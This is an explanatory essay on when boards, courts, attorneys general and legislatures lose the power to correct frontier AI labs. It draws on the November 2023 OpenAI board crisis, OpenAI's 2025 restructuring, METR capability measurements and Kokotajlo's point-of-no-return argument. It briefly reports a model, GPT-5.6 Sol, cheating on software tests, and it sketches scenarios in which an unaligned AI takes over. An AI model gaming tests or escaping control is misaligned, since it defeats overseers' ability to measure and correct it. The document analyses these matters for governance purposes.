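# When it becomes too late to correct an AI lab's course: the timing of outside and institutional intervention

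## What it means for correction of an AI lab to come too late

Frontier developers, or labs, are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their managers usually decide alone what to train, which safeguards to build and when to release a model, but a board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, a judge can block a transaction, and a legislature can forbid a practice. Correcting a lab means that someone other than the managers who chose its course changes what it trains, deploys or commits to, or who controls it. A lever is a means of doing this, such as a dismissal, a court order, an export control or a statute.

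The levers for correcting an AI lab stop working after a while. A court that could have stopped a sale in March may be too late in June because the sale has gone through. A government may be able to keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) inside one company, but not after outsiders have copied them. A lever's point of no return is the date after which it no longer works, and that date may come long before anything visibly goes wrong.

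The labs' own leaders now ask for outside limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reprinted from the American news site Axios, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have authority to block training or releases. Amodei had made a first appeal on 12 September, and the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after the first appeal there were no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, opposes Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", by which he means rules whose fixed costs large companies can absorb but start-ups can't.

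Rivalry is the usual explanation for why a company would ask others to stop it instead of stopping itself, and it is the one given in 80,000 Hours' podcast transcript *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Every week that one lab holds back, a competitor can release a better model and take its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security around a model called Astra. But it wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A pause that managers choose for themselves is not correction in any case, because they can end it whenever they like.

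### Who holds a lever, and what it reaches

Eight kinds of actor can try to correct an AI lab's course. Their powers vary by country and by company charter, so the table is approximate. It gives more weight to American arrangements because most frontier developers are American.

| Who | What they can touch | What limits them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board of directors | Who runs the company, its budget, its commitments | Needs staff and investors to go along |
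| Staff | Their own labour, and what the public learns | No formal say in decisions |
| Investors | Money for the next round; votes, where their shares carry them | They usually gain when the company grows faster |
| Courts | The conduct of the parties to a case | Somebody with a right to sue has to do so, in time |
| State attorneys general | Breaches of state law, the use of charitable assets | The law of one state |
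| Regulators | Whatever a statute already lets them inspect, license, fine or forbid | The same statute |
| Legislatures | The duties of every company in their territory | Slow procedure, and the border |
| Groups of states | Training and chip supply wherever the members govern | They have to agree, and then check on each other |

Staff cannot order a lab to change course, but no lab yet trains a model without them, and they see developments early. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation of one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, with putting AI safety in the spotlight. According to the account that Ya Libnan reprinted, by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this and said that Anthropic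 had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first training stage of its next model by six weeks.

Independent testers have no power to make a lab change course. They can give a warning, but someone listed in the table has to act on it. 80,000 Hours reports that the people who tested Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

Interventions that reach more labs tend to take longer. A board can change its own company's leadership in an afternoon but has no power over other companies. A group of states could bind every company, but probably only after years of negotiation.

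### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people trying to reduce the risk of AI takeover should plan around the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thought people were wrongly planning around the day on which AIs are in firm political control, ordering humans about and monopolising violence, which could come years later. His starting point was career advice. If AI systems may take over the world soon, a plan that is slow to produce results is a bad one, because the results may come too late.

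In one of his three examples, a lab has built an AI agent that surpasses humans and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue what its makers intend. Competitors will soon have their own version, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger before they deploy it. Only another unaligned system could then oppose it. Conquering the world might take the deployed system years, but it would already be too late to prevent that.

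Or suppose that no superhuman system exists. Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, capabilities improve much faster than safety research, and the systems make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was smaller.

Correction could also come too late if AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that neither governments nor AI projects can take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people worried about AI has broken up or become worse at seeking the truth.

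The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, had made the same point about existential risk in general. The effects of climate change lag so far behind their causes that the point of no return can pass long before the harm arrives. Ord advised focusing on when somebody can still do something about an event, rather than on when the event happens.

Public statements about how much time is left to change the course of AI are now common. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a November 2026 post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that what humanity does over the next year will greatly affect the world it ends up in. The article also cites an earlier warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. In September, Jim VandeHei (2026) had written in *Behind the Curtain* that it was not too late to change course.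 It is hard to tell whether the three disagree, because only Hinton mentions who is supposed to act and none of them says how long acting would take.

Readers commenting on Kokotajlo's essay made a related complaint. One objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some set of interventions, whereas the date of an earthquake is a fact about the world. For example, a one-kilogram ball falling from a great height gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second. Someone with a net that tears at 19.6 kg·m/s has two seconds to catch it, and someone with a net twice as strong has four. The moment when it becomes too late to catch the ball therefore depends on the net.

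The objection was also that people lose influence over something as large as the development of AI through countless events, most of them small, so any single date is at best an approximation. A pessimist could say that most of that influence was lost years ago, when OpenAI opened, or in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything else to work on the problem. Kokotajlo had partly conceded this at the end of his essay, where he allowed that the loss might be gradual and might have begun already. In the discussion he added that he measured the loss against the influence people have now, so earlier losses don't count.

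The objection looks right when applied to the idea of one date for everybody, but it is much weaker against the idea of a date for each lever. A limitation period ends and a merger closes on a particular day, and a file leaves a server at a particular minute. Outsiders' total influence can therefore decline smoothly while they lose individual levers one by one. Some levers, especially political ones, fade without a clear end, and for those a point of no return is a guess with a wide margin of error.

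### Late in law, late in practice, physically late

It matters how a lever ends, because the remedies differ.

Legally, a correction comes too late when whoever could have sought it has lost the right to do so. The limitation period may have run out, a regulator's window for objecting to a deal may have closed, or the parties may have signed away the claim. The lab might still be easy to change in every other respect. Lawmakers can sometimes extend the deadlines they set, and another actor with a different right may still be in time.

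Correction comes too late in practice when it would do more damage than politicians will accept. The legislature may still have the power to forbid the product, but once employers, hospitals and pension funds depend on it, no majority will vote to do so. The economy full of profitable narrow AIs that Kokotajlo describes is an example. This point has no clear date, and people who would lose money from a correction have a reason to claim early that it has passed. Correction can also become politically possible again. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests that serious international cooperation might become feasible only after incidents bad enough to force political leaders into it.

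Physical lateness means that nobody can undo what has happened, and people can only limit the harm. Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, or a thief has stolen them, no court order will bring the copies back. The AI governance researcher Peter Barnett has listed ways governments lose control of AI, and some such losses would be just as irreversible.

Physical lateness applies to a particular act, not to the lab as a whole. Once a lab has trained a dangerous model, it is too late to prevent the training, but if the lab has kept the model on its own servers, there may be plenty of time to prevent its release.

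### Why people wait

If the ways of correcting a lab stop working over time, it makes sense to use them early, but David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why this is hard. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widely embedded that changing it is expensive and slow. This problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, applies fairly strongly to AI, because even the developers can't reliably predict what the next model will be able to do.

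Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, in which small changes can spread and grow. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that in such systems the case for a strong intervention may get weaker as the evidence gets better. They use an epidemic as an analogy. In the first weeks, a government knows very little, but closing the border may contain the disease. Months later, it knows much more, but the disease is everywhere and closing the border achieves much less.

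They also argue that where harm spreads exponentially, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burden of early precaution usually just adds up. Their example of a precaution is demanding more guardrails as soon as interim red-teaming results (from testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour) look bad, without waiting for the final study. As an invented illustration, suppose that precaution imposes a burden of one unit a month, and that the harm begins at one unit and doubles every four months. After a year the total burden is 12 units and the harm is 8, so waiting looks sensible. After two years the burden is 24 and the harm is 64, and after three years the burden is 36 and the harm is 512.

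That example depends on the harm doubling. If it grows by a fixed amount each month, or fades, the familiar objection to precaution holds, because spending on guardrails and giving up benefits averts very little harm. Kolt and colleagues limit their argument to risks that are likely to spread fast, and they leave to future work how a regulator should recognise such a risk in a specific setting.

Acting early also carries a risk. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It worries both that such processes are too slow and that the Act may prove premature, fixing institutions on a path that doesn't match how AI develops. A bad early law would itself have to be corrected, which also takes time.

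### The latest start date

Lead time is the time from the first sign of a problem to the moment a lever takes effect. Somebody has to notice, somebody has to decide, then they have to act, and the action has to take hold. For a person about to begin work the noticing is over, and only the remainder counts:

latest start date = point of no return − remaining lead time

If a statute's point of no return is 30 months away, and drafting the statute, passing it and bringing it into force takes 24 months, work has to begin within six months. After that, the statute can no longer take effect in time, even though nothing at the lab has visibly changed.

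Hinton's "maybe a year" shows why it is worth subtracting the time an intervention takes from its deadline. If he means a law must be in force within a year, and the law would take two years, the latest start date passed a year ago. If he means Congress must vote within a year, the outlook is less bleak, but drafting should already be under way.

In reality nobody knows the point of no return, so it needs a probability. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 12 to 48 months away, a range of 36 months. A lever that takes 24 months, begun now, succeeds if the point of no return falls after month 24. That covers 24 of the 36 months, which makes 67%. Begun in six months, the same lever takes effect at month 30, with 18 of the 36 months still ahead, and the chance is down to 50%. More generally, if work begins after *s* months and the lever takes *L* months, then

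$P(\text{success}) = \frac{48 - s - L}{36}$

as long as *s + L* lies between 12 and 48; below 12, success is certain. Now take a lever that takes a day. It works now, and it works equally well in six months, because in this example the point of no return cannot arrive before month 12. Its holder can spend most of a year gathering evidence without giving anything up. The holder of the slow lever loses nearly three percentage points for each month spent on the same thing.

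| Lead time | Begun now | Begun in 6 months | Begun in 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | almost 100% |
| 12 months | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| 24 months | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 36 months | 33% | 17% | 0% |

The formula depends only on the sum of the start time and the lead time, so cutting a month from the lead time has the same effect as starting a month earlier. This is useful because nobody can start earlier than today. If a legislature saves nine of the 24 months by drafting its statute in advance, the chance of success rises from 67% to 92%. Standing inspectors, or a finding agreed in advance to trigger action without a new debate, would also save time.

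Compare that with what better forecasting would buy. Imagine that an oracle tells the legislature today exactly when the point of no return will come. In a third of cases the date falls before month 24, and a legislature with a 24-month lever loses those cases whether it knows the date or not. Perfect foresight leaves the chance at 67%. Cutting the lead time to 12 months takes it to 100%, with no forecasting whatever. So shorter lead times can substitute for foresight, and here they do better than foresight could. (An oracle would still help in other ways. It might persuade a reluctant legislature to begin, or spare it a costly law that it had time to postpone.)

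The numbers in this example are invented, and the even spread is assumed for simplicity. If the point of no return lay between 6 and 24 months away, the 24-month lever would be too slow even if begun at once, and the effort should go into something quicker. The example also gives both levers the same point of no return, which real levers seldom share. A power to halt a lab within a day could also be used for a bad reason. That risk seems tolerable where the halt is easy to lift, but much less so where it isn't.

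### How fast the labs' models change in the meantime

The labs keep working while others prepare to intervene. The best-known measure of their pace is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

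A two-hour horizon means that METR would expect the model to succeed half the time on a task that takes a person two hours. Models usually finish such a task several times faster than a person does, so the two hours are not how long the model works unattended. The result also doesn't extend to every two-hour job, because the test tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. The task times are also closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of somebody who knows the project.

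METR published its first time-horizon results in March 2025. They covered 170 tasks and 13 models, and showed that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching 59 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Infobae, *Inteligencia artificial*, 2025). METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days on a larger task suite and 109 days on the older one. Most other estimates from 2026 are near four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the doubling time was 3.6 months after the update of 20 November.

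Over a 24-month lead time, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four. If legislators started drafting a law for models with a one-hour horizon, models would have reached about 11 or 64 hours by the time it took effect. A slow measure could therefore be far out of date on its first day, though nobody has shown at what horizon any particular form of intervention stops working.

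The measurements have become less reliable for the most capable models. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with the task suite it was using up to the November update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, with a central estimate of 12. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

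The November update added much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models now complete tasks about a working week long, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's own staff (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update also covered work that calls for judgment, which the models did badly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

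Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the whole scale is misleading. Figures from inside the companies show models succeeding 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. If the gap stayed fixed, it would only delay the forecasts, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, slow interventions have more time to work than the chart suggests. METR's investigation of Anthropic, however, found roughly two years of progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its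 own development?* Naam objects that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence cut from the published report.

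## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and takes him back, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefit everyone. In 2019 it added a company that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and under the bylaws they could remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced the departure of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a statement that still described the nonprofit as the governing body for all OpenAI activities (OpenAI, 2023). By 22 November he had been reinstated, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

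Much of the detail became public only through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The witnesses testified under oath, but about two years or more after the events, and some had a lot to lose. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, still holds OpenAI shares worth roughly $7 billion, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

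### The five days

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Helen Toner, a policy researcher on the board, testified that the dismissal began with a conversation in which Sutskever raised those concerns. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered her testimony, report that she described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single decisive act.

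The three directors who didn't work at OpenAI (Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) asked Sutskever for supporting documents. He wrote them a 52-page memo, based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it by a disappearing link because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

On Thursday 16 November, four of the board's six members signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If any one of the four had refused to sign, the dismissal would not have had a majority.

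On Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had very little notice.

Accounts of that weekend contradict each other. The press reported on Saturday that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but on Sunday the board said it stood firmly by its decision to dismiss him. In a text to Murati that night, Altman asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Murati had meanwhile taken steps to rehire him, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

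On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg. Field puts the final count above 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman that he was dismissed. He later called signing a "Hail Mary" and testified that he had expected the company to collapse otherwise.

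The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chairman. Toner and McCauley left. When Altman formally returned as chief executive on 29 November, he confirmed that Sutskever would not be a director either, Fortune (2023) reports. Altman did not immediately regain his own seat, but he had some influence over who sat on the board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included the old board's departure and a new one approved by Nadella.

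### Why the dismissal did not hold

The dismissal was legally sound. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports that WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to review the affair, found that the old board had acted within its discretion. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three were still a majority of the four remaining directors and could lawfully have refused to reinstate Altman.

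The board needed employees to keep working at OpenAI, and a pending share sale gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. For most staff at a private company, such a sale is the only way to turn shares into cash, and Altman's removal put it in doubt. Employees who were counting on the money had a reason to sign the letter demanding his return, whatever they thought of his honesty.

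It is unclear how much the money mattered. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about his own shares. Murati's messages show that she worried about losing researchers to Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind or to Musk, and on Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support to prevent it. The fact that nearly everyone signed the letter is also weak evidence of what any of them believed, because people have little reason to hold out once most of their colleagues have signed.

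OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and for the computers on which it trained its models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and later another $10 billion in cash and computing credits. The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology. Some members of the team led by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, thought this access went further than Altman had told them, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志 that summarizes a book on OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao.

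Employees who threaten to resign usually risk their income and their projects, but OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft, which had the money and computers to let them continue their work. The offer also meant that the board might have held out and still failed to correct anything. Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, as long as his hand was not on AGI. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, Altman would have led most of the same people in the same research, and the nonprofit would have had no say in it.

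Sutskever recalled a meeting during the crisis at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. She may have been right in principle, since a nonprofit founded to make AI safe could prefer no company to a dangerous one. But while Microsoft's offer was open, destroying OpenAI would probably have moved the work elsewhere without ending it.

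The directors also had no dependable successor. They had chosen Murati, whose complaints had helped persuade them to dismiss Altman, but she would not serve unless the board first convinced the staff that its decision was legitimate. Toner testified that Murati never told her own team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati gave a different account at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, saying she had known at every moment that she had to provide stability and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted.

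The board improvised its search for a new chief executive. Two technology executives, including Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, reportedly turned down the job before Shear took it. The board also talked to Anthropic about a merger. In a deposition reported by Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever said that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement". He said that he opposed the merger, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner had suggested it. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner denies arranging the call with Anthropic and denies that the other directors favoured a merger. On either account, the directors were discussing the company's future with a competitor days after dismissing its chief executive, which suggests they may not have had a plan.

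The board's statement of 17 November gave no example of what Altman had concealed, and two days later Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner, was still guessing at the reasons for his dismissal. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to colleagues early that Sunday. It gave their "best understanding" of the events, in which the main cause was a dispute between Sutskever and his boss. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation, and he described the episode as "amateur city".

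In December Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to pursue its mission, according to Fortune (2023). She gave specific examples in an interview in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*), six months after the employees had made their choice.

### What the directors knew, and what the review found

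WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. They concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, that its concerns were not about product safety, security or finances, and that trust had broken down. Altman then rejoined the board.

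Some of the testimony is hard to reconcile with the statement that safety played no part. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the directors' warning signs, and reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the directors and that he regretted the misunderstandings.

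The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. A board that can't believe what its chief executive tells it about safety reviews has both a trust problem and a safety problem, and could describe its complaint as either. Murati described her concerns as completely related to management.

There are reasons to be cautious about both the review and the old board's case. The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. According to OODA Loop, the lawyers submitted a report, but Altman later recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, and someone involved disputed his recollection. The old board's case relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had not checked her account of the safety review with the lawyer concerned, because he fully believed her. He said he had since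 learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

### Had the board's power already lapsed?

The dismissal may have failed because the board had already lost its practical power over Altman before it tried to use it. If so, even a careful board would have failed, and the useful question is when it lost that power. Alternatively, the board may still have had the power and used it badly.

The best evidence that the board had already lost the power to correct OpenAI's course is Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and the company's staff. Nothing the directors could have said on Friday would have changed who owned the computers or ended Microsoft's access to the technology. On this view, the board's power began to decline with the 2019 deal and declined further with each new investment, until by November 2023 the directors could dismiss Altman but his backers could rebuild the company elsewhere. But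 no board tried to remove him between the 2019 deal and November 2023, so there is no way to tell which investment was decisive, if any was.

The share sale is a poor candidate for a point of no return, because the obstacle it created would have shrunk with time. The sale was pending in November, which made that month an unusually bad time to act. Once it had closed, employees would have had cash in hand and less to lose from a dispute among the company's leaders. They would still have owned other shares and hoped for other sales, so the problem would not have disappeared. But if the sale was what defeated the board, waiting a few weeks might have helped.

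Several facts fit bad execution better. In their letter, the employees objected to how the board had dismissed Altman and to its replacing Murati within two days. The directors could have handled both differently. However, people who wanted Altman back for other reasons would also have preferred to complain about process. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports WilmerHale's finding that the directors had not foreseen how much they would destabilise the company and had given Altman no chance to respond.

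The texts between Altman and Murati also cast doubt on the idea that the outcome was settled in advance, because neither wrote as if they had already won. At about half past two on Monday morning, when Microsoft was already backing him, Altman asked how things were going and Murati told him "this is very bad". He wrote that he was still willing to walk away if that would help, though he may have been posturing. She thought that sending the directors the employees' letter wouldn't matter.

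Hours later Murati told Kevin Scott that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed the petition. If the board had agreed beforehand on how to respond to a staff revolt, Sutskever might not have joined it. The board might also have got Murati to defend in public what she had told the directors in private.

But better preparation would also have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan, because the board would have had to tell Microsoft, interview successors and check the evidence with the people concerned. He might then have persuaded one director to withdraw, which would have ended the majority. Sutskever's secrecy was therefore reasonable, even though it left the board with untested evidence, no allies and no explanation ready. To prepare openly, the board would have needed a safer majority, or a standing succession plan that it could discuss without revealing any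 intention to use it.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the board's power had weakened a great deal but had not lapsed. Because OpenAI depended on Microsoft, a dismissal could succeed only if the directors kept the senior staff on their side or gave Nadella a reason not to hire Altman, and they did neither. A well-prepared attempt might have worked, but nobody knows what Microsoft would have done if the directors had come to it beforehand with documents and a credible successor.

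### Signs beforehand, and how early they appeared

The directors could have noticed most of the obstacles long before November 2023. The intervals below are estimates of the time between the first date someone could have seen each sign and the dismissal.

| Sign | First visible | Time before the crisis | Who could see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company supplies both money and computers | The 2019 Microsoft deal | About 4 years | Directors, senior staff |
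| Staff can own part of the company | The for-profit arm of 2019 | About 4 years | Directors, staff |
| A senior executive complains in writing about Altman's management | 30 September 2022 | 13 to 14 months | Altman; perhaps not the directors |
| Directors learn of a major release from social media | ChatGPT, end of November 2022 | Just under 12 months | Directors |
| A large employee share sale is pending | Autumn 2023 | Probably 1 to 2 months | Directors, staff, investors |
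| No successor has agreed to serve and defend the decision | Any time somebody asked | Up to the last day | Directors |

The ChatGPT episode was probably the most useful warning, because the directors could notice it without an investigation. Toner saw screenshots of the product on Twitter. She was not surprised, and according to Daily Journal (2026) she told the court that she was used to the board not being informed. The board, which was legally in charge of the company, did not hear about OpenAI's best-known product until after its release.

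Staff shares and a dominant backer are much weaker signs on their own, because many technology start-ups have both and their boards still replace chief executives. At OpenAI the backer could also take over the work, so its access to the technology was the sign to watch. Murati's written complaints were ambiguous too. In 2022 she objected to constant panic and shifting priorities, which are common complaints about bosses at fast-growing companies.

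If the directors had begun preparing when ChatGPT launched, they would have had nearly a year. They signed the dismissal in a day, but Sutskever's concerns had been building for about a year by then, and a new chief executive needs weeks or months to win over the staff. The board's lead time was therefore more than a year, most of it before the dismissal, and the board had planned almost nothing for the period afterward. The directors could have required notice of every release, or settled on a successor, within a few months. A second supplier of computers on Microsoft's scale would have taken much longer to arrange, and the managers would have had to agree to look for one.

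## OpenAI's change of corporate form: conditions set in 2025, a lawsuit dismissed as late in 2026

When Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, the nonprofit's board kept legal control of the company. The board later proposed giving up most of that control. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

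Outsiders tried to correct this in two ways. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated with OpenAI before the change took effect, and the nonprofit stayed in control. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued over the whole move from charity to business, and lost in May 2026.

### The plan and the retreat

OpenAI planned the restructuring so that it could raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors needed ordinary shares to invest on that scale. Investors in its recent funding rounds had secured the right to withhold promised money, or reclaim it with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. SoftBank later made half of a $40 billion investment depend on the restructuring.

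Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review before OpenAI published the plan. She opened it on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the intended conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, so OpenAI formally needed a promise from each not to object.

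Former employees criticised the plan within a day. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of AI policy, feared that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the corporation would leave the corporation free to become a "normal company" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024). In April 2025, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to act on what they called the diversion of charitable assets for private profit (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) replied that it was complying fully with its legal obligations.

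Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter published the same month, made the most detailed case against the plan. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and about ten former OpenAI employees. They argued that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose was to make AGI safe and beneficial and money could not buy it as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

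The signatories also warned the attorneys general that they would give up their own power by allowing the plan. The nonprofit's directors owe the public a duty that an attorney general can enforce, but the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation owe no such duty, and only its shareholders can sue them for neglecting its purpose. If the attorneys general had allowed the plan and regretted it two years later, they would have had very little power left to intervene.

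On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings's office also credits the "engagement and prompting" of Jennings and Bonta. Both sides had reasons to be polite, and Musk's lawsuit was pending, so it is hard to say how much each pressure contributed. But OpenAI had wanted the December plan, and giving it up risked annoying investors, so it is unlikely to have done so if the two offices had been indifferent.

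In the same announcement, OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' returns. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

### The conditions of October 2025

Nearly six months of negotiation followed. California signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI immediately completed the restructuring. Jennings's review had taken just over a year.

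Under the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit controls the corporation through a special class of shares. As long as the nonprofit holds them, it alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets as a whole or create most new kinds of voting shares. However, the nonprofit's board can give up these shares.

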